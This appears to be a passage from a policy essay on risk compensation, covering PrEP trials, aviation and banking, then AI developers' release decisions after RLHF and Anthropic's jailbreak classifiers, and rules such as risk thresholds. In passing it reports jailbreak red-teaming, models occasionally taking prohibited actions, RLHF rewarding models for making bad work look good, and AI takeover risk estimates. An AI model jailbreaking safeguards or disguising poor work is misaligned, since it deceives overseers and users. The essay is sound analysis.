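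Medical trials can test the effect of knowledge more directly, because researchers control what participants know. Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Doctors worried that people on PrEP would use condoms less. But participants in a placebo-controlled trial don't know whether they are taking the real drug, so the usual comparison between groups can't measure this risk compensation, as *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis* explains.

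Researchers can ask trial participants what they believe they are taking. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* reports that those who thought they had the real drug did not go on to have more receptive anal sex without a condom. The estimated risk ratio was 0.9, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 1.4, so the data could not rule out a fairly large increase. *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* points out that participants in the early trials also didn't know whether the drug worked. Even those who thought they were taking it therefore had only weak reason to believe they were safe.

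The Partners PrEP Study came close to the ideal design by accident. It enrolled 4,747 people in Kenya and Uganda whose regular partners had HIV. *The effect of oral preexposure prophylaxis on the progression of HIV-1 seroconversion* reports that in July 2011 the trial's monitoring committee advised ending the use of placebo because the drugs worked so well. Participants had not known what their pills contained, but now they knew they were protected. A systematic review, *Effectiveness and safety of oral HIV preexposure prophylaxis for all populations*, reports that they then tended to have less condomless sex with their HIV-positive partners but more with other people. The increase with other people looks like offsetting, but with no placebo group left for comparison, other changes over those years could also explain it.

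Most trials in which people knew they were taking PrEP found no compensation. In the same review's three such trials comparing PrEP with no PrEP, condom use was similar across the groups or rose slightly over time. A later trial in Senegal is a harder test, because sex workers can charge more for sex without a condom and protection from HIV might have made that more attractive. Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, randomly assigned 500 women in Dakar to early or delayed referral for PrEP.

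Early referral didn't appear to reduce condom use. It raised the share of women using PrEP by 34.5 percentage points, and the share who reported using condoms with all of their last three clients by 11 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 21.2). But Toh and colleagues could include only 308 of the 500 women in their analysis, relied on what the women told them, and followed them for eight months at most. They could have missed a moderate amount of offsetting, especially if people take years to trust a new drug.

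In *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation Following PrEP Initiation*, 1,013 people without HIV in Kenya and Uganda knowingly started PrEP, an HIV-prevention drug. Within a month, the proportion of couples having condomless sex fell from 65 to 32 percent. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the drug may have contributed little to the fall. The paper also mentions studies of men who have sex with men, which suggest that some risky behaviour increases after people start PrEP.

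People's predictions about their own behaviour are more pessimistic than most of these results. *Preparing for the Rollout of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis (PrEP)* describes a survey that gave women in Kenya and South Africa short stories about sexual encounters and asked what they would do. Depending on the story, 27 to 40 percent said they would be more likely to take a risk if they were on PrEP. These answers were only intentions, and the women in the Dakar trial reported behaving differently.

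The road and medical evidence suggests that people offset a safety gain only if they believe in it, but that many who believe in it still change their behaviour very little. Neither finding transfers easily to AI companies. Drivers don't receive reports on the beams in their car doors, but executives do receive risk estimates, and a working safeguard will probably lower those estimates even if its makers keep it secret from the executives. The findings of little change also come mostly from people protecting their own bodies, and a company whose failures would harm outsiders may lack their reasons to stay careful.

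### Halving the distance between aircraft

Evidence about organisations is scarcer. Klick and Stratmann (2003), in *Offsetting Behavior in the Workplace*, found that more safety inspections led to higher death rates in major US industries during the 1990s. They tried to adjust for inspectors visiting the most dangerous workplaces first. But state-level death rates can't show whether workers had become careless, employers had, or the adjustment had failed.

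Air traffic offers a clearer case, because the authorities recorded both the safety gain and how they used it. Altimeters work out height from air pressure, and older ones were less accurate higher up, so controllers kept aircraft 2,000 feet apart vertically above 29,000 feet, rather than the 1,000 feet used lower down. By the 1990s, better altimeters and autopilots let aircraft hold a height much more precisely.

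Authorities halved the vertical gap between aircraft flying at 29,000 to 41,000 feet, from 2,000 feet to 1,000. They could have kept the larger gap and had a lower risk of collision. The change, known as reduced vertical separation, began over the North Atlantic in 1997 and reached Europe in 2002 and the United States in 2005. It raised the number of cruising levels in that band from seven to thirteen, so more aircraft could fly at the heights where they burn the least fuel.

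A target level of safety limited how much of the gain the authorities could use in this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, allowed at most 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours from aircraft losing their vertical separation for any reason. Technical errors in holding height could account for up to half of that. Analysts estimated how often aircraft at neighbouring levels would pass over each other and how often their height errors would be large enough to close the gap. Airlines generally had to prove that their aircraft met a stricter standard before using the new levels, and monitoring agencies kept measuring how accurately aircraft held their height.

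Nearly everyone would accept this kind of offsetting, because passengers got cheaper flights and fewer delays, and an outside body decided how much risk was tolerable. Secrecy would not have prevented it. If one manufacturer had kept its altimeter design secret, rivals would have found it harder to copy, but the authorities would still have halved the gap once enough aircraft carried accurate instruments.

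It also shows how a target can fail. In some regions, including the North Atlantic, monitoring agencies later estimated that the total risk was above the target, mainly because of human mistakes, such as a crew flying at a level it had not been cleared to use. Better altimeters don't prevent those mistakes, and closer flight levels make some of them more dangerous. A developer could make the same error if it used the step checker to justify a stronger agent whose worst failures the checker can't detect.

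An AI developer would also find it much harder to run such a system. Aviation authorities can measure height errors on thousands of flights and calculate how often those errors would cause a collision, but nobody has comparable data on catastrophes from AI.

### Banks that hold measured risk steady

Banks show what can happen when an organisation keeps to its own risk limit but measures the risk badly. Many use a figure called value at risk. At the 99 percent level, a bank's one-day value at risk is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred.

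Suppose a bank has $5 billion of its own capital and a rule that its value at risk, the one-in-a-hundred loss, must not exceed $1 billion. Its models estimate this loss at 1 percent of its assets, so it can hold $100 billion of assets, mostly bought with borrowed money. Its leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, is then 20. After a calm year, the estimate falls to 0.5 percent. The bank can now borrow another $100 billion and hold $200 billion of assets. Its value at risk is still $1 billion, but its leverage has doubled to 40.

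In general, if the bank limits its measured loss to a fixed multiple m of its capital (here 0.2), and v is the measured loss per dollar of assets, its leverage is m/v. Halving v therefore doubles leverage, even though the bank still follows the same rule.

The danger is that the calm year was misleading. A 3 percent fall in asset values would have cost the smaller bank $3 billion, which it could have survived, but it would cost the larger one $6 billion, more than all its capital. A smaller shock can also do harm if it makes the models go back to estimating a loss of 1 percent, because the bank would then have to sell half its assets, probably while other banks with similar models are selling theirs.

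Economists Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin found in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (2014) that large US banks' leverage was high when their measured risk was low and fell when measured risk rose. This is probably the closest parallel to risk-tolerance offsetting by an AI developer. A bank can expand without anyone there becoming more reckless, because staff follow a fixed risk limit that allows more borrowing when measured risk falls. However, their data can't show exactly how much of the borrowing was caused by lower measured risk, since a booming economy can both calm markets and encourage banks to borrow.

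After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators added a limit that does not depend on measured risk. The Basel Committee, which coordinates banking rules between countries, had seen many banks build up too much leverage while their risk-based figures still looked healthy. Under the Basel III rules agreed in 2010, a bank's core capital must be at least 3 percent of its total exposure, which is roughly its assets plus certain other commitments. That caps leverage at about 33 to 1. The bank in the example could hold only about $167 billion of assets instead of $200 billion, however low their measured risk.

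A capability limit on AI systems would work in much the same way, because a better safety estimate would not loosen it. A known weakness of the banking rule is that it treats a safe government bond like a risky loan, so a bank at the limit can earn more by swapping the bond for the loan. Regulators therefore kept the risk-based rules as well. A developer at a capability limit might save money on safeguards, since better safeguards would no longer earn it permission to build a stronger system. Preventing that would require separate safety requirements.

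Regulators can count a bank's assets and capital fairly well, but there is no agreed measure of how capable an AI system is. A comparable limit for AI would therefore be harder to define and easier to get round.

### An experimental AI race

None of these cases involves people who see themselves as racing to build a technology. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play competing companies in pairs, and analysed data from 338 participants.

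In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe move advanced the player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5 steps, and Unsafe moves paid slightly more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the points.

A player who won the race could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30 percent chance of a setback. Lowering the maximum works like a safety improvement because it makes the same behaviour less dangerous. If players offset the improvement, they should choose Unsafe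 more often.

| Maximum setback risk | Participants | Unsafe share of moves after round 1 | Setback risk for a winner who played Unsafe that often |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 50.8% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60 and 90 percent groups. They found no significant difference, and the 60 percent group chose Unsafe no more often than the 90 percent group did. This is a fair test of offsetting because players in the 60 percent group could have cancelled the whole benefit of the lower maximum by choosing Unsafe about 85 percent of the time.

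Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often. (One caption states the opposite, but the group averages and regressions both show this increase.) Even so, they offset very little of the gain. A typical winner's risk was 6.4 percent, compared with 5.6 percent if they had behaved like the 60 percent group. They could not have offset the gain fully, because a player who chose Unsafe every time still faced a risk of only 10 percent. The groups also differed in makeup, with about 69 percent of the 10 percent group coming from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. After the researchers controlled for characteristics such as nationality, the difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe was no longer significant.

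The rival's behaviour seemed to matter more. Players whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of choosing Unsafe themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern after their planned tests had failed, so it needs confirming in a new experiment. The link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance in another version of the analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless from the start.

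The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. After rounds when both players chose Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices.

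The prize may explain why the level of risk made so little difference. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 points. A player who makes a single Unsafe move wins outright and can expect about 99 points if the maximum risk is 90 percent, or 109 if it is 10 percent. Pulling ahead therefore adds at least 40 points, while lowering the maximum risk from 90 to 10 percent adds only about 10. This resembles the models of competing developers in which a small lead decides who wins. It suggests that when competitors already have an overwhelming reason to take risks, a safety gain changes their behaviour little. Most of the gain then remains, but the competitors are still acting recklessly.

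This counts against the idea that people take more risk whenever risk falls, but it is weaker evidence about companies. The players had only a few pounds at stake, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt rivals and the public. They also had only two options, so they could not respond to lower risk by building something more ambitious. No player saw the risk fall partway through a race, as it would for a developer that was already holding back a finished agent when the step checker arrived.

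## What AI developers do when safeguards improve

Some AI companies whose safeguards improved have published enough about their decisions for outsiders to look for offsetting directly. This evidence is limited because companies choose what to publish and seldom say what they would have done without a particular safeguard.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, who led some of this work at OpenAI, saw it as a first step toward training systems whose work is too hard for people to judge unaided. He thought researchers would struggle to do that before they had the simple version working.

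RLHF also helped turn language models into products. In 2023, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Christiano defended the research against people who thought it had sped up AI development. One critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, and guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3 and that ChatGPT was much easier for the public to use. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

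Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of it. Christiano estimated that the launch of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic thought 8 to 16 weeks. Both figures are guesses about ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF accounts for only part of its effect.

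The argument so far is about direct spillover, but the critic also pointed out that RLHF lets developers stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. That is closer to offsetting. Suppose OpenAI already had an equally useful chatbot but was afraid of what it might say in public. By removing that fear, RLHF would have changed the release decision, as Trammell suspected it may have done at some companies. But if RLHF mainly made the answers more helpful, it changed the product. One round of training can do both, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

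Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which users nicknamed Sydney, offers a rough comparison. Microsoft launched it in early 2023, and it was soon hostile to some users. The critic relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* cited the chatbot as a sign that companies release whatever they have. If both are right, Microsoft didn't need RLHF to feel comfortable about launching, but would have had a better product with it. That points towards spillover, at least at Microsoft, though OpenAI may have been more cautious.

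Keeping RLHF from outsiders would not have prevented either effect at OpenAI, where Christiano's colleagues put their own research into production. It might have slowed other companies down, though Christiano thought someone would have developed RLHF eventually.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic's scaling policy required these protections for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to such weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not established that the model needed the protections, but could not rule it out.

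The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers, language models that read a user's requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones as they appear. Anthropic's staff described which uses to prohibit, which to allow, and which were acceptable but close to dangerous ones. They then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. The main purpose was to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's protections. Anthropic worried most about those that extract detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field. The first classifiers covered only biological weapons, and outsiders Anthropic paid to attack them still found a few jailbreaks that might have worked.

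There is no sign that Anthropic held back a finished model until the classifiers were ready. It expected its next model to come near the threshold, so it started work early to develop and test the protections before it needed them. A company that plans this well will never have a stronger model waiting for a safeguard, even if it would have refused to release one without it. The lack of a visible delay is therefore very little evidence about offsetting.

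But the classifiers probably did save some time. It takes longer to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold as the model gets closer to it, and Anthropic was still working this out when it released Opus 4. Its policy required the stricter protections unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Without the classifiers, Anthropic would have had to finish that evaluation before releasing the model or break its own rule. The delay might have been a few weeks if the evaluation had cleared the model, but otherwise it could have lasted until somebody invented a good enough safeguard.

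Direct spillover was probably tiny. The classifiers use extra computing power and stop the model from answering, so a capabilities team has little reason to want them. They are much more like interval arithmetic than like RLHF, and MIRI would presumably have been happy to publish them.

Anthropic had described the classifiers in a research paper before it released Opus 4, and it pointed readers to that paper for details of how to build their own. Publication had no obvious effect on the release, because Anthropic had invented the method and its own staff installed it. It could have helped rivals protect and then release their models, but none of these documents show whether that happened. Anthropic also withheld some of its safety work, which did not stop it from releasing the model. It did not reveal which weapons scenarios worried it most, in case the details encouraged someone to try them.

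### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. On 24 February it gave its staff an early version, which turned out to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April it gave only a small group of partners access, for cybersecurity work. Anthropic was worried mainly about hacking, and noted that its scaling policy had not required it to restrict access. In the areas the policy did cover, the company thought catastrophic risk was low, and it expected the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

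This restraint applied only to outsiders. Before letting staff use the model widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking, for the first time, whether it might damage the company's own systems. The risk of misaligned behaviour inside the company delayed internal use by a day, compared with the months that outsiders waited because of the risk of public misuse. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, but it also reported that its models had on rare occasions taken clearly prohibited actions, and that it had discovered some oversights in its evaluations late in the process.

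On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing the restriction, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. A limited group got Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. The main change since April was a new set of classifiers, which flag requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a request is flagged, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

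The classifiers did well in the tests Anthropic reported. They stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody in that test was trying to evade them. In a separate programme that paid outsiders to attack the safeguards, more than 1,000 hours of work produced no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial.

In April, Anthropic said it hoped to offer models this capable to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June, it said its safeguards were now robust enough, and that its priority had been to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if that meant blocking many harmless requests. Companies rarely say so plainly that a safeguard changed a release decision. The publication of safety research seems to have played no part in this decision, since Anthropic described the new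 classifiers as an extension of its own earlier ones.

### How much of the safety gain was left

In the Mythos case, a developer used a safety gain to release a stronger model, but the case doesn't show how much of the gain this used up. For hacking, we can make a rough calculation because Opus 4.8 is used as a substitute. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts to get help from a model, and suppose Opus 4.8 gives useful help in 1 percent of them, while an unprotected Fable would do so in 10 percent. Before the release, attackers get useful help 10 times.

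Now suppose Anthropic releases Fable and the classifiers miss 5 percent of the attempts. Fable handles those 50 attempts and helps with 5 of them. Opus 4.8 handles the other 950 and helps with 9.5, so the total rises from 10 to 14.5. If Anthropic had instead withheld Fable, put the same classifiers in front of Opus 4.8 and refused every request they caught, the total would have fallen to 0.5. With these invented numbers, releasing Fable more than offsets the safety benefit of the classifiers.

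The result doesn't depend much on the numbers. An attacker whom the classifiers catch gets the same help as before the release, and an attacker whom they miss gets more. Better classifiers can make the increase in help very small, but they can't turn it into a decrease.

Other changes may have made hacking less dangerous overall despite the release, which gave the public a much more useful model. Anthropic began retaining records of all use of its Mythos-class models for 30 days, which should help it notice attacks spread over many requests. Organisations in Project Glasswing were also repairing their software. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether hacking did become less dangerous.

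Anthropic may also have had reasons for the timing that were unrelated to risk. Fable 5 cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview, and in June Anthropic was still so short of computing power that it planned to limit subscribers' access after the first two weeks. A company that can't serve everyone has some reason to restrict a model to a few customers, whatever the model's risks.

Since then, Anthropic has released further models in the same two forms, including Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic still acknowledges that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available carries risks. But once it had worked out how to release one such model, it could release successors without another long public wait. A study that counted only the first release after a new safeguard would miss these later releases.

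### Wei Dai's argument and the replies

Dai argues (see the first section) that solving a problem company leaders can see leads them to release sooner, which leaves less time for problems they can't see. In this respect, he compares it to working on capabilities. Making an obscure problem visible gives leaders a reason to wait, and Dai considers this almost as good as solving the problem.

The same project can therefore go from helpful to harmful. Someone may start work on a problem that only a few specialists understand and explain it so well that executives refuse to release a model until somebody solves it. Dai thinks the researcher should then consider moving to another obscure problem, even though habit and institutional interests will favour carrying on. He also applies this reasoning to MIRI. If MIRI convinces the public to hold back only because misaligned AI might take over, a breakthrough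 in alignment would remove that reason for caution while other dangers remained.

The Mythos case fits the first half of this argument well. Executives can easily understand that criminals might use a model to break into computers. Anthropic held the model back for that reason, and released a similar one when it had a way to address the risk. The second half fits less well. In April Anthropic also warned that its alignment methods could easily prove inadequate for significantly more advanced systems, and said it was alarmed at how fast the world was moving towards them. Anthropic understood this problem well enough to describe it, but went on developing stronger models. Perhaps leaders wait only when a problem is both easy to see and already present in the model they are about to release.

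Many who replied to Dai doubted that leaders wait even for those. One wrote that, given the right incentives, people are amazingly good at failing to notice obvious problems. Another thought that software companies had become used to releasing products early and fixing them later, ever since they stopped shipping them on discs. A third thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because its written specification for how its models should behave was poor.

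Dai answered that his argument could be restricted to problems that would delay a release. He suggested that for most companies these include a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons or says it wants humans to go extinct. This preserves the argument's logic but greatly narrows its scope. Much safety research deals with problems that have never delayed a release, and Dai's reason for avoiding visible problems doesn't apply to it. His concern seems strongest for research on blocking misuse, such as Anthropic's classifiers.

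Another commenter was suspicious of any argument that we shouldn't improve something because people will respond badly. The commenter said the standard reply is that "good things are good", and a more sophisticated one is to fix the bad response. Dai pointed out that people who build more capable AI could defend themselves in the same way, since nearly everyone eventually wants AI that is both capable and safe. The commenter thought capabilities research was different because it builds the dangerous thing directly, whatever anyone else decides.

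"Good things are good" seems a reasonable starting assumption, since most of the studies of drivers and patients found that people kept at least part of a safety gain. But the assumption doesn't help decide whether a particular improvement is an exception. Fixing the bad response to an improvement is the better suggestion, and for AI developers it would mean limiting what they release.

Christiano's view, as Dai summarises it, is that work on visible problems is also useful practice, because some of them are prerequisites for solving obscure ones. For example, researchers who work on aligning today's models with RLHF gain knowledge and skills that they will need to align systems too advanced for people to supervise directly. Dai asks whether there are still more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another participant in the discussion thought the best time to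 work on a danger may be just when it becomes visible, because researchers can then run experiments on it instead of speculating.

How convincing this is depends on whether the practice carries over. Researchers learned from RLHF how to train models on expensive human judgments, and several proposals for supervising stronger systems build on it. But another commenter cited RLHF as the main example of a visible fix that makes hidden problems worse. It rewards answers that people like, so it can reward a model for making bad work look good. Both could be true, and the balance probably varies by technique.

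Safety research can also fail, and Dai's argument applies less to those cases. One commenter noted that if published attacks keep beating published defences, the results support a more cautious policy. Withholding those results from developers and governments would give them one less reason to wait.

### How much restraint there is to lose

A commenter on Trammell's model raised the same doubt about leaders. The commenter saw no real restraint in 2024 that safety work could relax, and thought the world might keep developing AI at nearly full speed until it ended in either disaster or success.

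Since then the answer has come to depend on the kind of risk. Anthropic kept Mythos-level hacking ability from the public for weeks, and it accepted safeguards on Fable that annoyed some paying customers. It was evidently holding back somewhat because of misuse, so a new safeguard could lead it to hold back less. There is much less evidence that worries about misalignment have slowed the training of new models or their use inside companies, so the commenter may still be largely right about research on misalignment.

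This evidence also comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which has published unusually full accounts of its decisions. Other developers may be holding back models without saying so, or may not be holding any back. If they aren't holding any back, a published safeguard could make a less careful company's products safer while leading Anthropic to release a stronger model.

Even for Mythos, it is hard to say how long Anthropic would have held the model back without the new classifiers. Anthropic expected rivals to catch up in 6 to 12 months, so if it would have waited for them, the classifiers brought the public release forward by about that long. If competition would have led it to release the model in June anyway with weaker safeguards, the classifiers didn't speed up the release and only made it safer.

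### Telling the two routes apart

Direct spillover and offsetting should leave different traces in what companies do.

| What to look at | Under direct spillover | Under offsetting |
|---|---|---|
| How a capabilities team trains its models | The team uses the safety technique | The team's methods need not change |
| Performance on ordinary tasks if engineers remove the technique | Falls | Stays about the same |
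| Time between finishing a model and releasing it | No particular reason to change | Gets shorter after a safety result |
| A company that can use a safeguard but can't see how it works | Learns nothing it can build with | May still release more, or sooner |
| The safeguard later turns out not to work | The stronger models keep their abilities | The company restricts access again |

RLHF passes the first test for spillover because developers use it to train their products. Anthropic's classifiers fail that test, and the Mythos case looks more like offsetting. Sorting cases this way doesn't measure how large the offsetting is. To estimate that, a researcher would need to know when companies finished their models, why they waited to release them, and how the risk changed afterwards.

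Companies rarely publish the first of these, and release dates can be misleading. Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had to keep foreign nationals from using either model and could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both for everyone. Access returned on 1 July. Someone measuring how long the public waited for the model could easily mistake those 19 days for caution on Anthropic's part.

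A more serious problem is that companies build safeguards because they want to release something. Anthropic began preparing the Opus 4 protections when it saw that its next model might need them, and it improved the Fable classifiers so that it could offer a Mythos-class model to the public. Releases will therefore tend to follow new safeguards even if the company would have gone ahead without them. A safety method that an outside group published and no developer had planned for would be more informative. If companies then released models they had been withholding, while similar companies that couldn't use the method continued to withhold theirs, the case for offsetting would be much stronger.

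There seems to be no published case of this kind, and no developer has published a comparison of its total risk before and after a release that a new safeguard made possible. A company could provide part of the missing evidence with little effort. Before testing a safeguard, its executives could write down what they would release, and when, if the safeguard worked and if it failed. Comparing the two plans would show how far they intended to offset the safeguard by releasing more capable models or releasing them sooner, although they might still change their minds if a rival moved first.

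## Thresholds and conditional commitments

Writing down release plans before testing a safeguard makes offsetting easier to see, but it doesn't stop executives from using up the safety gain. A rule might stop them. However, a risk threshold, which forbids a step while its estimated risk is above a stated level, doesn't necessarily preserve the gain and can even cause offsetting.

### How a risk threshold responds to a safety gain

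In Trammell's model, before the step checker exists, the developer has a safety level S of 2, a capability C of 1, and a chance of survival P of 0.61. If a regulator now requires P to be at least 0.61, C can be at most half of S, because P depends only on the ratio of C to S. When the checker doubles S to 4, the rule allows a C of 2. The developer raises C to 2, and P returns to 0.61. If C had instead been capped at 1, the checker would have raised P to 0.78.

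This developer would have gone to C = 2 without any rule, so the threshold made no difference. With a more reckless developer, the threshold itself causes the offsetting. Suppose the developer sees no value in life without its system (k = 0) and is already at its technical ceiling of C = 2. Without regulation, it stays there, and the checker raises P from 0.37 to 0.61. Under the threshold, it has to start at C = 1, where P is 0.61. With the checker, it can then move up to C = 2, where P is still 0.61.

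Under the rule, the checker's whole safety gain is offset, when none of it would have been otherwise. But people are exactly as safe after the checker arrives as they would have been without the rule, and until then the rule kept them much safer. The share of a safety gain that survives offsetting is therefore a poor test of a rule.

A threshold does more good when it is stricter than the developer's own choice. If engineers reuse the checker and raise the technical ceiling to 3, the original developer (k = 1) would go to C = 3 and P would fall to 0.47. The threshold keeps C at 2 and P at 0.61, which prevents the harm from direct spillover even if the nonprofit publishes everything. A regulator can also tighten the threshold as safety improves. If the regulator required P to be at least 0.70 once S reached 4, C could rise to about 1.4, and the developer and the public would share the gain.

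A threshold loosens whenever assessors believe that S has risen, whether or not they are right. Suppose they believe the checker has raised S to 4:

| True S with the checker | P under the risk threshold (C = 2) | P under the cap (C = 1) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 2 (the checker does nothing) | 0.37 | 0.61 |

In the last row, the threshold permits a large increase in danger because of a safeguard that doesn't work, while the cap leaves the danger unchanged. Bank regulators added their leverage limit for much the same reason.

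The main argument for thresholds is that they reward safety work. With k = 1, the developer's expected payoff, P(C + k), is 1.21 before the checker. The checker raises it to 1.82 under the threshold and 1.56 under the cap. Because the developer wants to survive, it still gains from safety work under a cap, but only a little over half as much. A fixed cap also denies people the benefits of stronger systems that have become safe.

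### Four ways to slow developers down

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four rules that the US government could impose on frontier developers, with example figures:

1. **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their frontier models, including those they use only internally. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their computing power on serving outside customers.
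2. **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies spend at least 70 percent on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable.
3. **Older models for AI research.** Companies may use a model to automate AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. **A risk threshold.** Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the company has to keep its existential risk below 1 percent a month.

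The government would start with the pause as a stopgap, then use either the second or the third rule while it works towards the risk threshold, which takes longer to prepare.

The second rule is almost the opposite of MIRI's approach to publication. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because most projects mix the two and companies know far more about their projects than regulators do. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of any research that counts towards the safety minimum, with limited exceptions. A company that passed off capabilities work as safety research would then have to fund all of it and share the benefits with its rivals.

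Publication doesn't prevent direct spillover here, but it removes much of a company's private reason to seek it. The group assumes spillover worth another 5 percent of computing power, which would double the effective share going to capabilities. Companies may also keep their best algorithms out of experiments they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real systems. The group suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, so that little would be lost if all of it went to capabilities, and raising it once the arrangement seems to work.

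The AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk threshold the best of the four, and it accepts some offsetting in arguing for one. It wants companies to advance when they have a strong case that doing so is safe, because more capable AI can then help with safety research and improve institutions. It also thinks that a fixed share of computing power provides most of its extra time at fairly low capability levels, when extra time is least useful. A risk threshold also gives companies a reason to take precautions other than going slowly, such as choosing a safer but less efficient design or withdrawing a model caught misbehaving.

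This is a good case for letting developers use some safety gains, but it depends on accurate assessors. The group expects companies to press assessors to find their systems safe. It also worries that a government could use such subjective judgments against a company it disliked. Another worry is that a rule about near-term risk would give companies too little reason to do long-term alignment research.

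The example threshold is not very strict either. In the group's worked example, 18 months of development at full speed carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the threshold would reduce that to around 40 percent. Gan's race model takes its figures from the same example.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Gan compares the rules in a model built around these figures. A risk ceiling limits the monthly hazard of a catastrophe, and a deadline limits how much later any level of capability may arrive than it would at full speed. The deadline is 12 months in the main scenario because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

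The hazard has two sources. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a certain strength in use, and it mounts up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, and depends on how far capability advances. Safety knowledge, K, reduces both:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−K)

Adding about 0.69 to K halves the hazard of any given model.

Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling requires about 5.8 halvings, which would take at least 17 months at 2.9 months per halving, the fastest rate in Gan's scenario. The developer has 30 months, since development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows another 12.

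If safety research produces less than 57 percent as much knowledge per month as Gan assumes, the necessary research would take more than 30 months, and no rule could keep both the ceiling and the deadline. Nobody has measured that rate, so a government that promises both is relying on an assumption.

When research is less productive than expected, a risk ceiling makes developers wait longer. A rule on shares of computing power leaves the dates alone and lets the risk change. Gan compares a developer that slows down just enough to stay at the ceiling with one that has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety research and only 7.7 percent on capabilities. Full speed carries a 75 percent risk in every row:

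| Productivity of safety research (1 = main scenario) | Delay under the ceiling | Risk under the ceiling | Delay under fixed shares | Risk under fixed shares |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 52 months | 95.1% | 12 months | 59.7% |
| 0.5 | 25 months | 81.6% | 12 months | 40.3% |
| 1 | 12 months | 64.5% | 12 months | 16.4% |

Safety research improves from the top of the table to the bottom. Under the ceiling, the developer uses much of the improvement to finish sooner, and the risk falls mainly because the developer spends fewer months at the limit. Under fixed shares, the developer can't finish sooner, so the whole improvement goes into lowering risk.

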